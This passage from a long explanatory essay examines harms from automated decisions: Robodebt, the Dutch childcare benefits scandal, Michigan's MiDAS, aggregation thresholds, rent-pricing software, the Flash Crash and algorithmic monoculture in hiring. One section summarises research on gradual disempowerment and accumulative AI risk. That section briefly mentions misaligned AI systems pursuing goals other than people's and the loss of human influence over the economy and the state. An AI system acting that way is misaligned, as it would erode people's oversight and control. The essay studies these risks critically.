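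Those refunds returned people's own money. Compensation came separately, starting with a class action settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers hadn't seen. The claimants could use these to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

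The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that there are about 125,000 registered claimants and that the total cost to the government is more than A$2.4 billion. In its 2015 budget, the government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion. Eligible claimants can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment that could bring more. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028.

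### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch government pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the final amount later. From 2013 the tax office used a risk-classification model to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning algorithm that gave each application a risk score. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, and the tax office could suspend payments to those families during the review.

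These officials knew that an application had scored highly but not why. If a sudden rise in childcare hours had caused the high score, for example, an official who knew this could have called the childcare centre and settled the matter. Without knowing the reason, the official had to search the whole file for problems.

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and Amnesty found that applicants without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that in May 2018 the tax office also still had records of the second nationalities of more than 1.4 million people, over four years after it should have deleted them.

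Discrimination also occurred outside the model. An internal investigation found that tax officials had instructions to consider people's nationality and appearance when assessing possible fraud, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). Fraud teams also investigated childminding agencies and stopped benefits for whole groups of parents who used them. Many families therefore came under suspicion without a high score from the model, and nobody has a reliable count of how many families the model selected.

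### Repaying a whole year for a small error

A check could be ruinous because the tax office applied the benefit rules on an all-or-nothing basis. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the tax office could reclaim the entire benefit for the year.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €14,000, of which the government pays €12,000 and the parents must pay the other €2,000. The parents can prove that they paid €1,700. They are €300 short, but the tax office reclaims the full €12,000, which is 40 times the shortfall. If the same thing happens three years in a row, they owe €36,000.

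The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld this approach for years. It changed its position in October 2019 and allowed the tax office to reclaim an amount in proportion to the error. Before then, an official who refused to reclaim the whole benefit would have gone against both the tax office's policy and the court's reading of the law.

A parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020. It found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and the tax office. The cabinet resigned the next month. A second parliamentary inquiry, which examined policy on benefit fraud more broadly, concluded in *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law", 2024) that all three branches of the state had failed people, and warned that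 this could happen again.

The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office twice. The first fine, €2.75 million in 2021, was for unlawfully processing data on nationality, including for automatic classification in the office's risk system, according to Enforcement Tracker. The second, €3.7 million in 2022, was for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters (Clifford Chance, *Dutch government fraud scandal leads to record breaking GDPR fine*, 2022). AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that the blacklist held 270,000 people.

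### Dutch compensation in 2026

About 69,600 parents asked the government to recognise them as victims, according to a progress report from Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publication service. Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000. According to official answers published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026), the average was about €40,400 and the total by the end of 2025 was more than €1.7 billion. Dividing the total by the average gives roughly 42,000 recognised victims.

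That number may be too high. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation without being victims. Its evidence, summarised in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), came from seven people closely involved in the assessments and from internal emails and memos. At €30,000 each, the mistaken payments would total at least €600 million.

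The finance ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said that nobody could reach a sound conclusion without reassessing every file. The ministry will not ask for the money back. NRC also found that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about the problem, which delayed help for the real victims.

The Dutch government had finished almost all of the basic assessments by the end of 2025, but many parents are still claiming for further losses. They can use the ministry's online service or tell their story to the foundation SGH, and four out of five choose SGH. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH completes about 300 claims a month and needs to complete at least 675 a month for everyone to have an offer by the end of 2027.

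Some of the harm cannot be compensated. As families fell into debt, authorities removed more than 2,000 children from their homes, according to Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026). The cabinet plans to apologise to them in January 2027. It will also reassess some of the removals, which might allow some children to return home, but a child removed at age six may now be an adult.

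### Michigan's MiDAS

The US state of Michigan had a similar failure with MiDAS, a computer system it used from 2013 to detect fraud in unemployment claims. MiDAS could decide by itself that someone had committed fraud, partly by spreading a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks, and the state then demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the amount. Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018) reports that the state's own review found errors in 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the software made alone between 2013 and 2015. Of another 22,589 findings in which a person played some part, 44% were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped, but a 44% error rate means their involvement was poor protection. Michigan later agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

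### Would a limit on money have helped?

Robodebt claimed an average of about A$4,070 per person (A$1.763 billion divided by 433,000). A rule requiring a person to decide any debt over A$10,000 would therefore probably have left most debts to the software, while a threshold of A$1,000 would probably have sent most to a person. Under a threshold based on cuts to regular payments, like the benefits agency's €200 a month, even large debts could have gone without a human decision, because the department often recovered them gradually from later payments.

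A low limit would have ended Robodebt in its planned form, because the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. If an officer needed two hours to check a file and contact the employer, 20,000 files a week would take 40,000 hours, the work of about 1,000 full-time officers. The department would have had to hire them or send fewer letters. It did hire large numbers of temporary staff, but to deal with enquiries when the online system failed.

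The software's own mistakes would also have affected which cases reached a person. Some errors made a debt too large, such as counting the same earnings twice when an employer's name didn't match, and these would at least have pushed cases over the limit. But the software would still have decided a wrong claim for A$600, even though that claim rested on the same unlawful method as one for A$6,000.

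In the Dutch case, a threshold of a few thousand euros would have required a human to make the decision to reclaim a year's benefit, but officials were already reviewing the files that the model selected. The threshold might have made a difference one step earlier, when payments stopped, although a single month's benefit could be too small to reach it.

### Would "significant effect" have helped?

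A standard like Article 22 of the GDPR would have covered Robodebt without a dollar threshold. When a government declares that someone owes it a debt, it changes their legal position, and taking several thousand dollars from someone on benefits plainly affects them significantly. Because no person was meaningfully involved in the online phase, a strict application of Article 22 would have prohibited that phase.

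However, Article 22 has an exception for decisions authorised by law. The Australian government insisted for years that existing law allowed averaging, so it would probably have claimed the exception too. The standard would have covered every debt, but enforcing it would have required somebody to challenge that claim in court, and the first judicial review to reach the Federal Court came only in 2019.

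The Dutch decisions were at least as serious for the families, but the tax office could have argued that an official reviewed each selected file. The EU Court of Justice's later ruling on credit scores would have weakened that argument if officials relied heavily on the model's scores. The GDPR took effect only in May 2018, about five years after the model came into use.

### Would a limit on the number of people have helped?

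A threshold based on the number of people affected would have applied to Robodebt earliest. The original plan was to review 866,857 possible overpayments, so a limit of 100,000 people would have applied before the department sent its first letter, provided the rule counted the people in the plan. The limited release that began in July 2016 had reached only about 1,000 recipients by its end, so a rule that counted only people already affected would have let the program continue until the full launch.

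Ministers and Cabinet had already approved Robodebt as a whole, and they knew it was large because the savings depended on its size. Cabinet didn't know that the scheme used income averaging or that lawyers had said the law must change. A rule requiring a human decision when a scheme affects many people would have helped only if it had also required whoever approved the scheme to see the legal advice and the pilot results. The Royal Commission concluded from the pilot that about 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

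Whether the Dutch case would have exceeded a limit of 100,000 depends on whom the rule counts. The model scored the applications of hundreds of thousands of families, which would have exceeded the limit, but far fewer families had to repay their benefits. If the rule had counted only those families, each year's total might have stayed below the limit. The next section discusses how to add up effects across decisions and years.

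### Would the EU AI Act have classed them as high-risk?

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. Robodebt reclaimed benefits, but it would almost certainly fall outside the Act, which generally excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. Robodebt just divided a number by the fortnights in a period and compared the result with another number. Technology lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, also says that Robodebt "was not technically an AI system".

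The Dutch model would probably count as AI because it learned from data. It would also be high-risk, since it helped the tax office decide whose benefits to check and reclaim. The tax office couldn't have avoided the high-risk classification by arguing that the model only prepared work for officials, because the model profiled people.

High-risk status could have improved the model. The Act requires providers to examine their data for bias, which might have exposed the effect of the nationality input. The people overseeing the model would also have needed to be able to interpret its output, so an unexplained score would have been hard to justify. The tax office would have had to assess the model's effects on fundamental rights before using it. But the office could have met these requirements and still reclaimed €12,000 over a missing €300, because the rule behind such demands came from its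 reading of benefits law.

If the Act had applied to both governments, it would have covered the Dutch model but not Robodebt, a simpler program that harmed about ten times as many people. To prevent another Robodebt, legislators need a rule that applies to automated decisions whether or not the software counts as AI.

### What a human decision could and could not have fixed

A threshold requiring a human decision would have helped with Robodebt only if the person deciding had the powers compliance officers used to have. In one of the 2015 trials, staff handled cases manually but still used averaging when people didn't respond, so they raised the same kind of unlawful debt. A staff member told the press in 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided.

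Even poor reviewers might have limited the damage by being slow. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, officers would have reviewed about 80,000 in four years, less than a fifth of the number of people from whom Robodebt claimed money. Under the old system, officers handled the worst overpayments first, so the department would probably have lost much less revenue than that ratio suggests.

In the Netherlands, human review did less to limit the harm. Officials may defer to a score, but they were also applying a rule that turned small mistakes into enormous debts, and the highest court upheld that rule until late 2019. Parliament, the courts or the tax office's leadership could have changed it. A consequence threshold could have prompted them to do so only if it had required them to review the rule itself, along with examples of its effects on families.

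A threshold would also not have made managers act on warnings they already had. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the Dutch tax office, wrote a memo advising that the office had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors disregarded the advice.

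## When do many small automated decisions amount to a large one?

If a benefits agency's software gets 2% of its decisions wrong and each error costs a household €300 on average, the expected loss per decision is €6, which hardly justifies a caseworker's time. Over 1,000,000 decisions a year, though, the software would make 20,000 errors and households would lose €6 million.

If N is the number of decisions, p the share that are wrong and L the average loss from a wrong one, the expected total loss is N × p × L. A threshold applied to one decision at a time depends only on L or p × L, not on N. If the agency made ten times as many decisions, households would lose €60 million, but the expected loss per decision would still be €6. A limit on the total expected loss does depend on N. If that limit were €1 million, a person would have to step in after about 167,000 decisions, or two months.

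Volume also turns a possible loss into a nearly certain one. Each claimant has a 98% chance of correct treatment, so an error in any one case is unlikely. But if the errors are independent, the yearly number will fall between 19,700 and 20,300 about 97% of the time. The agency's managers can't say who will lose money, but they know almost exactly how many people will. (Errors with a shared cause are less predictable, especially when many organisations use one model.)

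The €6 million total doesn't show which decisions cause the loss. It might come from 800,000 small adjustments, with 1.25% wrong and each error causing a €100 loss, and 200,000 refusals, with 5% wrong and each error causing a €500 loss. Each group contains 10,000 errors, but the refusals account for €5 million of the loss. About 20 full-time caseworkers could take over the refusals.

Even when automated decisions add up to a large loss, people might not do better. If caseworkers got 3% of cases wrong at the same average loss, giving them every decision would raise the yearly loss to €9 million.

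### Addition, tipping points and feedback

Multiplying the damage from one decision by the number of decisions gives the right total only if each decision does the same damage however many others there are. This fails when there is a tipping point, because extra decisions do little harm until their number passes some level, and then the damage jumps. It also fails when there is feedback, because each decision changes the conditions for the next.

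Rent-setting software shows how small automated decisions can add up across a country. RealPage, a Texas company, recommends rents to landlords every day, though landlords do not have to follow the recommendations (Fortune, 2025). In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that coordinated pricing through the software cost renters in the affected buildings an average of $70 a month in 2023, or 4% of their rent. The estimated total was $3.8 billion, which implies about 4.5 million apartments. The average overcharge would be far below a limit like the benefits agency's €200 a month.

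The estimate comes from a model in which the Council assumed that landlords with the same software priced like one large landlord, and compared those rents with what the landlords would have charged independently. RealPage complained that the Council had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024). The Council presents the $70 as a rough average and the total as a lower bound, because landlords without the software can also charge more once their competitors do.

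On 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash, a trader used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, which summarises the regulators' report, explains that the program sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If traders exchanged 100,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 9,000 in the next.

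According to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by one of the regulators' commissioners, the contracts were worth over $4 billion and buyers were already scarce that afternoon. High-speed traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived. Many traders then withdrew. Some securities ended up trading at absurd prices, according to Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, and the regulators counted more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from those of moments before.

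The same trader had earlier sold a similar quantity partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, and the market absorbed them. The speed of the sales mattered as well as their total. The program's role in the crash remains disputed. Chilton said there was no single culprit, and Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to US charges over deceptive orders that prosecutors said had contributed to the crash.

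RealPage's software also involved feedback. A landlord who was alone in raising rents by $70 would lose tenants to the building next door, so the overcharge depended on other landlords doing the same. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments, alleges that the company sent RealPage daily data on its leases. RealPage used this data to recommend rents to Willow Bridge's competitors, and used their data to recommend rents to Willow Bridge. High rents in one building could therefore help to raise the rents recommended for others.

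An experiment on the social network X gives clearer evidence of feedback because it had a comparison group. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, but those who switched it off did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists. Anyone could switch feeds with one click, but users kept following those accounts afterwards, so the earlier rankings still affected what they saw.

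### Why a person at each building didn't help

Landlords could reject RealPage's recommendations, so a human was often in the loop. But the government alleged that RealPage pushed landlords to accept recommendations automatically and made it burdensome to reject them. In one product, a manager had to give a business reason separately for each floor plan. A more careful manager might not have helped renters either, since the landlord profits from the extra $70 in rent and can't see from one building how the software affects a city.

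The US government's settlement with RealPage mostly changes the software instead. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage generally can't use competitors' non-public data to recommend a rent, and the lease data it trains its models on must be at least 12 months old. RealPage also can't make it hard for landlords to reject a recommendation. A monitor will check compliance for three years. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported on 19 May 2026 that a federal judge had approved the deal.

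RealPage paid no damages to the government and admitted no wrongdoing, and WSOC-TV reports that North Carolina is continuing its own case. Renters sued separately and will receive nearly $360 million under settlements that a court approved in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). That is less than a tenth of what the Council of Economic Advisers estimates renters overpaid in 2023 alone.

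### Small choices and harmless torturers

In *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), the economist Alfred Kahn described how small choices can produce a result that nobody chose. His example was the railway to Ithaca, New York. Travellers preferred to drive or fly in good weather, so the railway lost money and stopped carrying passengers, although it had been the only reliable way to travel in bad weather. Travellers had chosen how to make each trip, but nobody had asked them whether they wanted to keep the railway.

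Suppose 10,000 residents would each have paid $20 a year to have a train available when it snowed, and the railway was losing $150,000 a year. The railway was worth $200,000 a year to them, so it should have been kept. But residents could pay only for journeys they took, not for the option of taking one later. Kahn's problem therefore arises partly because markets give people no way to express a preference about the combined result of their purchases.

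In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considered whether small acts that are harmful only in combination are themselves wrong. He imagined a thousand torturers, each with a different victim, who each turn a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together the turns cause the victim agony. In a second version, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand victims' machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that the torturers still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together cause harm.

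Shelly Kagan offers a different explanation in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of each purchase is one chicken. Kagan argues that the torture case works the same way. If the victim goes from comfort to agony, some turns of the switch must make a difference that the victim would report, and any given turn might be one of them.

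Julia Nefsky replied the same year that this doesn't follow. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, although removing all of them does. Likewise, the difference between comfort and agony doesn't prove that any single turn changes how the victim feels. Mark Budolfson (2019) objects to the chicken calculation. Real suppliers keep spare stock and throw some away, so the chance that one purchase changes an order may be far below 1 in 25.

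This dispute matters less for a benefits agency. The agency makes all million decisions itself, like one torturer who turns every switch, so it is responsible for the total on either view. The question is harder when a thousand organisations each cause a little of the harm. Even if Kagan is right, a per-decision threshold does not work, because the correct expected loss from each decision is €6, which is below the threshold.

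### Reversible delegations and an irreversible loss

Ithaca's travellers could go back to the train on any day until it stopped running. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns of a similar risk when people hand work and decisions to AI. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers can hire a human buyer again next month, but the paper argues that many such choices together could lead to an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

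Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that institutions serve people partly because institutions need them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI did most of the work, governments could raise their revenue from AI companies and would have less reason to keep citizens prosperous or listen to them. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

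Reversing course would become harder for several reasons. People stop learning skills that they expect AI to replace, so there may be no trained buyer to hire. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Attempts to protect people in one area can also weaken them in another. For example, if the state supports citizens who have lost their jobs to AI, it gains economic power over them.

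*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" risk, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms slowly make society less able to recover from shocks, until it reaches a tipping point. In the paper's imagined 2040, a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. The world might have recovered from such an attack earlier, but now it collapses. The paper doesn't specify how much accumulated harm would be too much, so it can't be used to set a numerical consequence threshold.

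Neither paper measures such a loss of influence or resilience, and critics doubt the mechanisms. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, points out that people would still own capital when they no longer earned wages, and that governments could tax AI systems' earnings. It argues that the more likely result is a small group of people with extreme power, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what people want. A reply, *Also very rough response*, argues that the danger remains even if AI systems do what their developers want.

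The essay also questions whether handing over decisions is bad, since a well-aligned AI might make better ones than people do. This is a serious objection to any threshold based on counting delegated decisions, because a high count is only weak evidence of whether people are worse off or could go back to making the decisions themselves.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both papers for including only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose jobs or rights tend to organise, and their resistance could slow or reverse the process. The criticism is fair, although Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken as economic power moves to AI companies, which can use it to influence politics and culture.

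The essay also points out that a gradual process leaves time to respond. But people can respond only if somebody notices the trend, and reviewing delegations one at a time won't reveal it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of economic output. Even someone who considers the risk small could use these measures to see whether it is growing.

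### Choosing what to count together

A limit on a total needs a time window. The benefits agency's €6 million a year is €500,000 a month, so a monthly limit of €1 million would never be reached, while a yearly limit of the same size would be reached after two months. If the limit applied to calendar years, an agency that caused losses of €900,000 in December and €900,000 in January could stay below €1 million in both years, whereas a rolling 12-month window would include the full €1.8 million. A useful window for the Flash Crash would have been minutes long, but a loss of human influence might take decades to show.

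The limit also has to specify whose decisions are added together. If one contractor ran the same software for four agencies of this size, each agency would account for €6 million of losses, and the contractor for all €24 million. EU banking law deals with a similar problem by counting connected borrowers together. A bank generally can't have more than 25% of its core capital at risk with one client or group of connected clients. For a bank with €1 billion of core capital, three loans of €100 million to subsidiaries of one company would together exceed the €250 million limit. Borrowers without a common owner also count as connected if the failure of one would probably cause the other to fail.

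Grouping losses by cause shows what a person could fix. The agency's 20,000 errors might come from dozens of unrelated faults or from a single bad rule. In Robodebt, one decision to stop income averaging would have prevented the false debts based on it, however small each was.

A caseworker can decide a single large case that crosses a threshold, but no single case is responsible when total losses reach €1 million. If caseworkers took over from that point, a claimant in March would get a human decision and an identical claimant in January wouldn't. It makes more sense for a senior official to decide whether the software should continue, and with what changes. The agency can also estimate total losses before launch by measuring the error rate on a sample of cases and scaling up, so that the official decides before households lose anything.

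### User counts, trading halts and cumulative assessments

The EU's Digital Services Act sets its threshold by number of users, which measures scope but not severity. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must do a yearly assessment of the risks it creates for society, reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The count is an average over six months, so one busy week doesn't change a platform's status. Regulators don't have to show that any single recommendation did harm for these duties to apply.

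Even a headcount can lead to a dispute about whom to count. The online shop Zalando reported over 83 million monthly users, but argued that it should count only those exposed to products from outside sellers. The EU's General Court ruled against it in September 2025 because Zalando couldn't tell which users had seen those products.

Stock exchanges use trading halts to deal with tipping points. US exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, except late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The rule depends on the combined effect of everyone's trades, so trading can stop before anyone has worked out which order caused the fall. During the Flash Crash, an automatic five-second pause in the futures market was enough for prices to steady and begin to recover.

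A badly chosen trigger for a pause can worsen the problem it is meant to contain. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt in stock trading after a 5% fall in share prices and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Both limits were reached on two of the first four trading days, as investors hurried to sell before the market closed, and the regulator suspended the system. A benefits agency could pause automated refusals whenever the daily number doubled, and have a manager find out why. It would have to keep paying existing claimants during the pause, or the safeguard could leave people without rent money.

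People in environmental law have the most experience with small decisions that slowly add up. In 1982, the ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts. Almost half of the marshes had disappeared between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of small conversions, though no one had decided to destroy them. To prevent this kind of loss, the EU's Habitats Directive requires an assessment of any project likely to have a significant effect on a protected site, either alone or in combination with other projects.

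From 2015, the Netherlands required no permit for a farm or building project that added no more than 0.05 moles of nitrogen (less than a gram) per hectare a year to protected land. The government expected a national programme to bring total nitrogen pollution down. In May 2019 the Council of State ruled that the programme broke EU law because it allowed new pollution before the promised improvements were certain, and thousands of projects stalled. Many protected sites already had too much nitrogen, so even a tiny addition could need a full assessment. The government had to decide which farmers and builders would cut their emissions to make room for others.

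## What changes when many organisations rely on the same model?

Suppose the same 100,000 people apply to ten employers, and each employer's software rejects 30% of them. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.6 in 100,000. If all ten employers use one model with one cut-off, they all reject the same 30,000 people. Each employer rejects 30,000 people in both cases, so none can tell from its own records whether the others reject the same people.

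Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or closely similar models, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop. A monoculture can be partial. If five employers shared one model and five shared another whose errors were independent of the first's, 9,000 people would fail at all ten. Hiring software is fairly concentrated. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) that over 60% of the Fortune 100 companies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue, in May 2023.

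A shared model also makes errors more likely to happen at the same time. Suppose a faulty update has a 1-in-10 chance each year of causing 50,000 errors at a benefits agency. Ten agencies with separate software can expect about one such failure a year between them, and they will almost never all fail in the same year. If they share the software, they will all fail together in about one year in ten, causing 500,000 errors, and have no such failures in the other years. The long-run average is the same, so a limit on expected losses would treat the two arrangements alike.

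### Two firms and a better algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an algorithm can leave employers worse off, even when the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own staff.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The two firms' staff make independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates accept any offer.

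Suppose there are three candidates, worth €100,000, €50,000 and nothing. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each extra pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let that factor be 2 for staff and 2.17 for the algorithm. Staff then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of the person a firm hires works out as follows:

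| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | €62,100 | €61,400 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | €63,800 | €61,800 |

Each of the two firms gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose it and get €61,800 each, but they would have got €62,100 each if both had relied on their staff. The algorithm raises the average value of the first person hired from €71,400 to €73,600, but lowers that of the second from €52,700 to €50,000. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss that person, whereas a second, independent ranking might have placed the candidate higher.

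Kleinberg and Raghavan's general proof needs two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the runner-up on the same list. This makes an independent ranking useful. The second is that the firm hiring second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate unhired.

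If the algorithm is only as accurate as the staff, a firm whose rival uses it does better by relying on its own staff, because their judgment is independent of the algorithm's. As the algorithm improves, this advantage shrinks until the firm is indifferent between the two. At that point, both firms would still be better off if neither used the algorithm, because each would face a weaker competitor. If the algorithm then improves slightly, both firms will use it, and both will be worse off than if neither did.

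The range in which this happens can be narrow. In the example above, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm once it puts the best candidate first 61% of the time. The losses can also be small, at about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's cases and about 0.2% in another, which has three firms. For some patterns of error, the effect disappears. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. Harm to employers is therefore a weak reason for a consequence threshold. But Kleinberg and Raghavan count only the value of the people hired, not what happens to those both firms reject.

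### Measuring outcome homogenisation

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use the term outcome homogenisation for the same people getting bad results from every decision-maker. They measure it as a ratio:

Outcome homogenisation = observed share of people who fail everywhere ÷ share expected if failures were independent

The expected share of people who fail everywhere is the product of the separate failure rates. A ratio of 1 means people fail everywhere as often as chance predicts.

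*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared how often commercial systems from 2020 to 2022 failed together with how often they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of 2,000 voice recordings, speech recognition from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If these errors were independent, all three systems would have failed on 0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 = 2.7% of the recordings. They actually all failed on 12.9%, about 4.9 times as many.

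The ratio can be high even when few people are affected. On another speech dataset, the three systems had error rates of 1.5%, 1.5% and 4.3%, and all of them failed on about 0.2% of the recordings. Independent errors would hardly ever have coincided, so the ratio is roughly 200. A threshold meant to limit scope should therefore be based on the number of people who fail everywhere, and the ratio should be used only to judge how much of that number is due to shared errors.

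Toups and colleagues examined eleven datasets, including some on facial expressions and the sentiment of written reviews, and in all of them found more shared failures than would be expected if the systems failed independently. Improving individual systems did little for the people whom every system failed. When one system improved, only about 10% of its improvement came on cases that the other two got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected.

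Independent failures are a demanding benchmark, because some cases are hard for everyone. On images of skin conditions, dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models' results. Replacing people with several different models could therefore reduce shared failures in some fields.

Models trained on the same data tend to fail the same people more often. *Picking on the Same Person* tested this on records of 1,000 German loans, with one model predicting whether a loan was good or bad and another whether it was large. Models trained on the same records failed on the same borrowers more often than models trained on separate records, even though the error rates were nearly identical. A lender that checks only its model's accuracy would miss this overlap. The experiment used a standard research dataset, so it doesn't show how often real lenders turn down the same people.

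The results for shared models were mixed. The researchers adapted a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which developers build other systems, to recognise jewellery in photographs of celebrities. Models trained from scratch failed together on the same photographs more often than models built on the shared model did. The number of organisations using a model is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how its use affects people.

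### Correlated errors in language models

An employer that buys a different model from its competitors may only partly avoid the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. In one dataset used in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

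Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Part of the agreement may have a benign explanation, since some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and accurate models may select those more often.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models score 60 résumés against job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, compared with the 75% who would have got none if every firm had used the same model. Using different models therefore greatly reduced the share of applicants rejected by every firm, but that share was still about sixty times what independent decisions would produce. Some of these applicants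 may have been poor matches for the job, in which case every firm was right to reject them.

The models in this test date from 2024 or earlier. If it is still true that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, an employer today would gain less variety by switching supplier. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) adds that correlated biases in language models lead to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring.

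### Four million job applications

The best evidence from real hiring is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, which covers about 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that had applicants play online games and scored the results with a separate model for each position. Pymetrics reused the results for 330 days, so someone who did badly could not try again at the next employer during that time. Pymetrics recommended against 41.8% of applications, and employers probably rejected most of those without a person reviewing them.

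Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average 41.8% chance of no recommendation, about 3% would have got none (0.418⁴). Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got none, which is also more than independence predicts, but that is only about 21 of 522 people.

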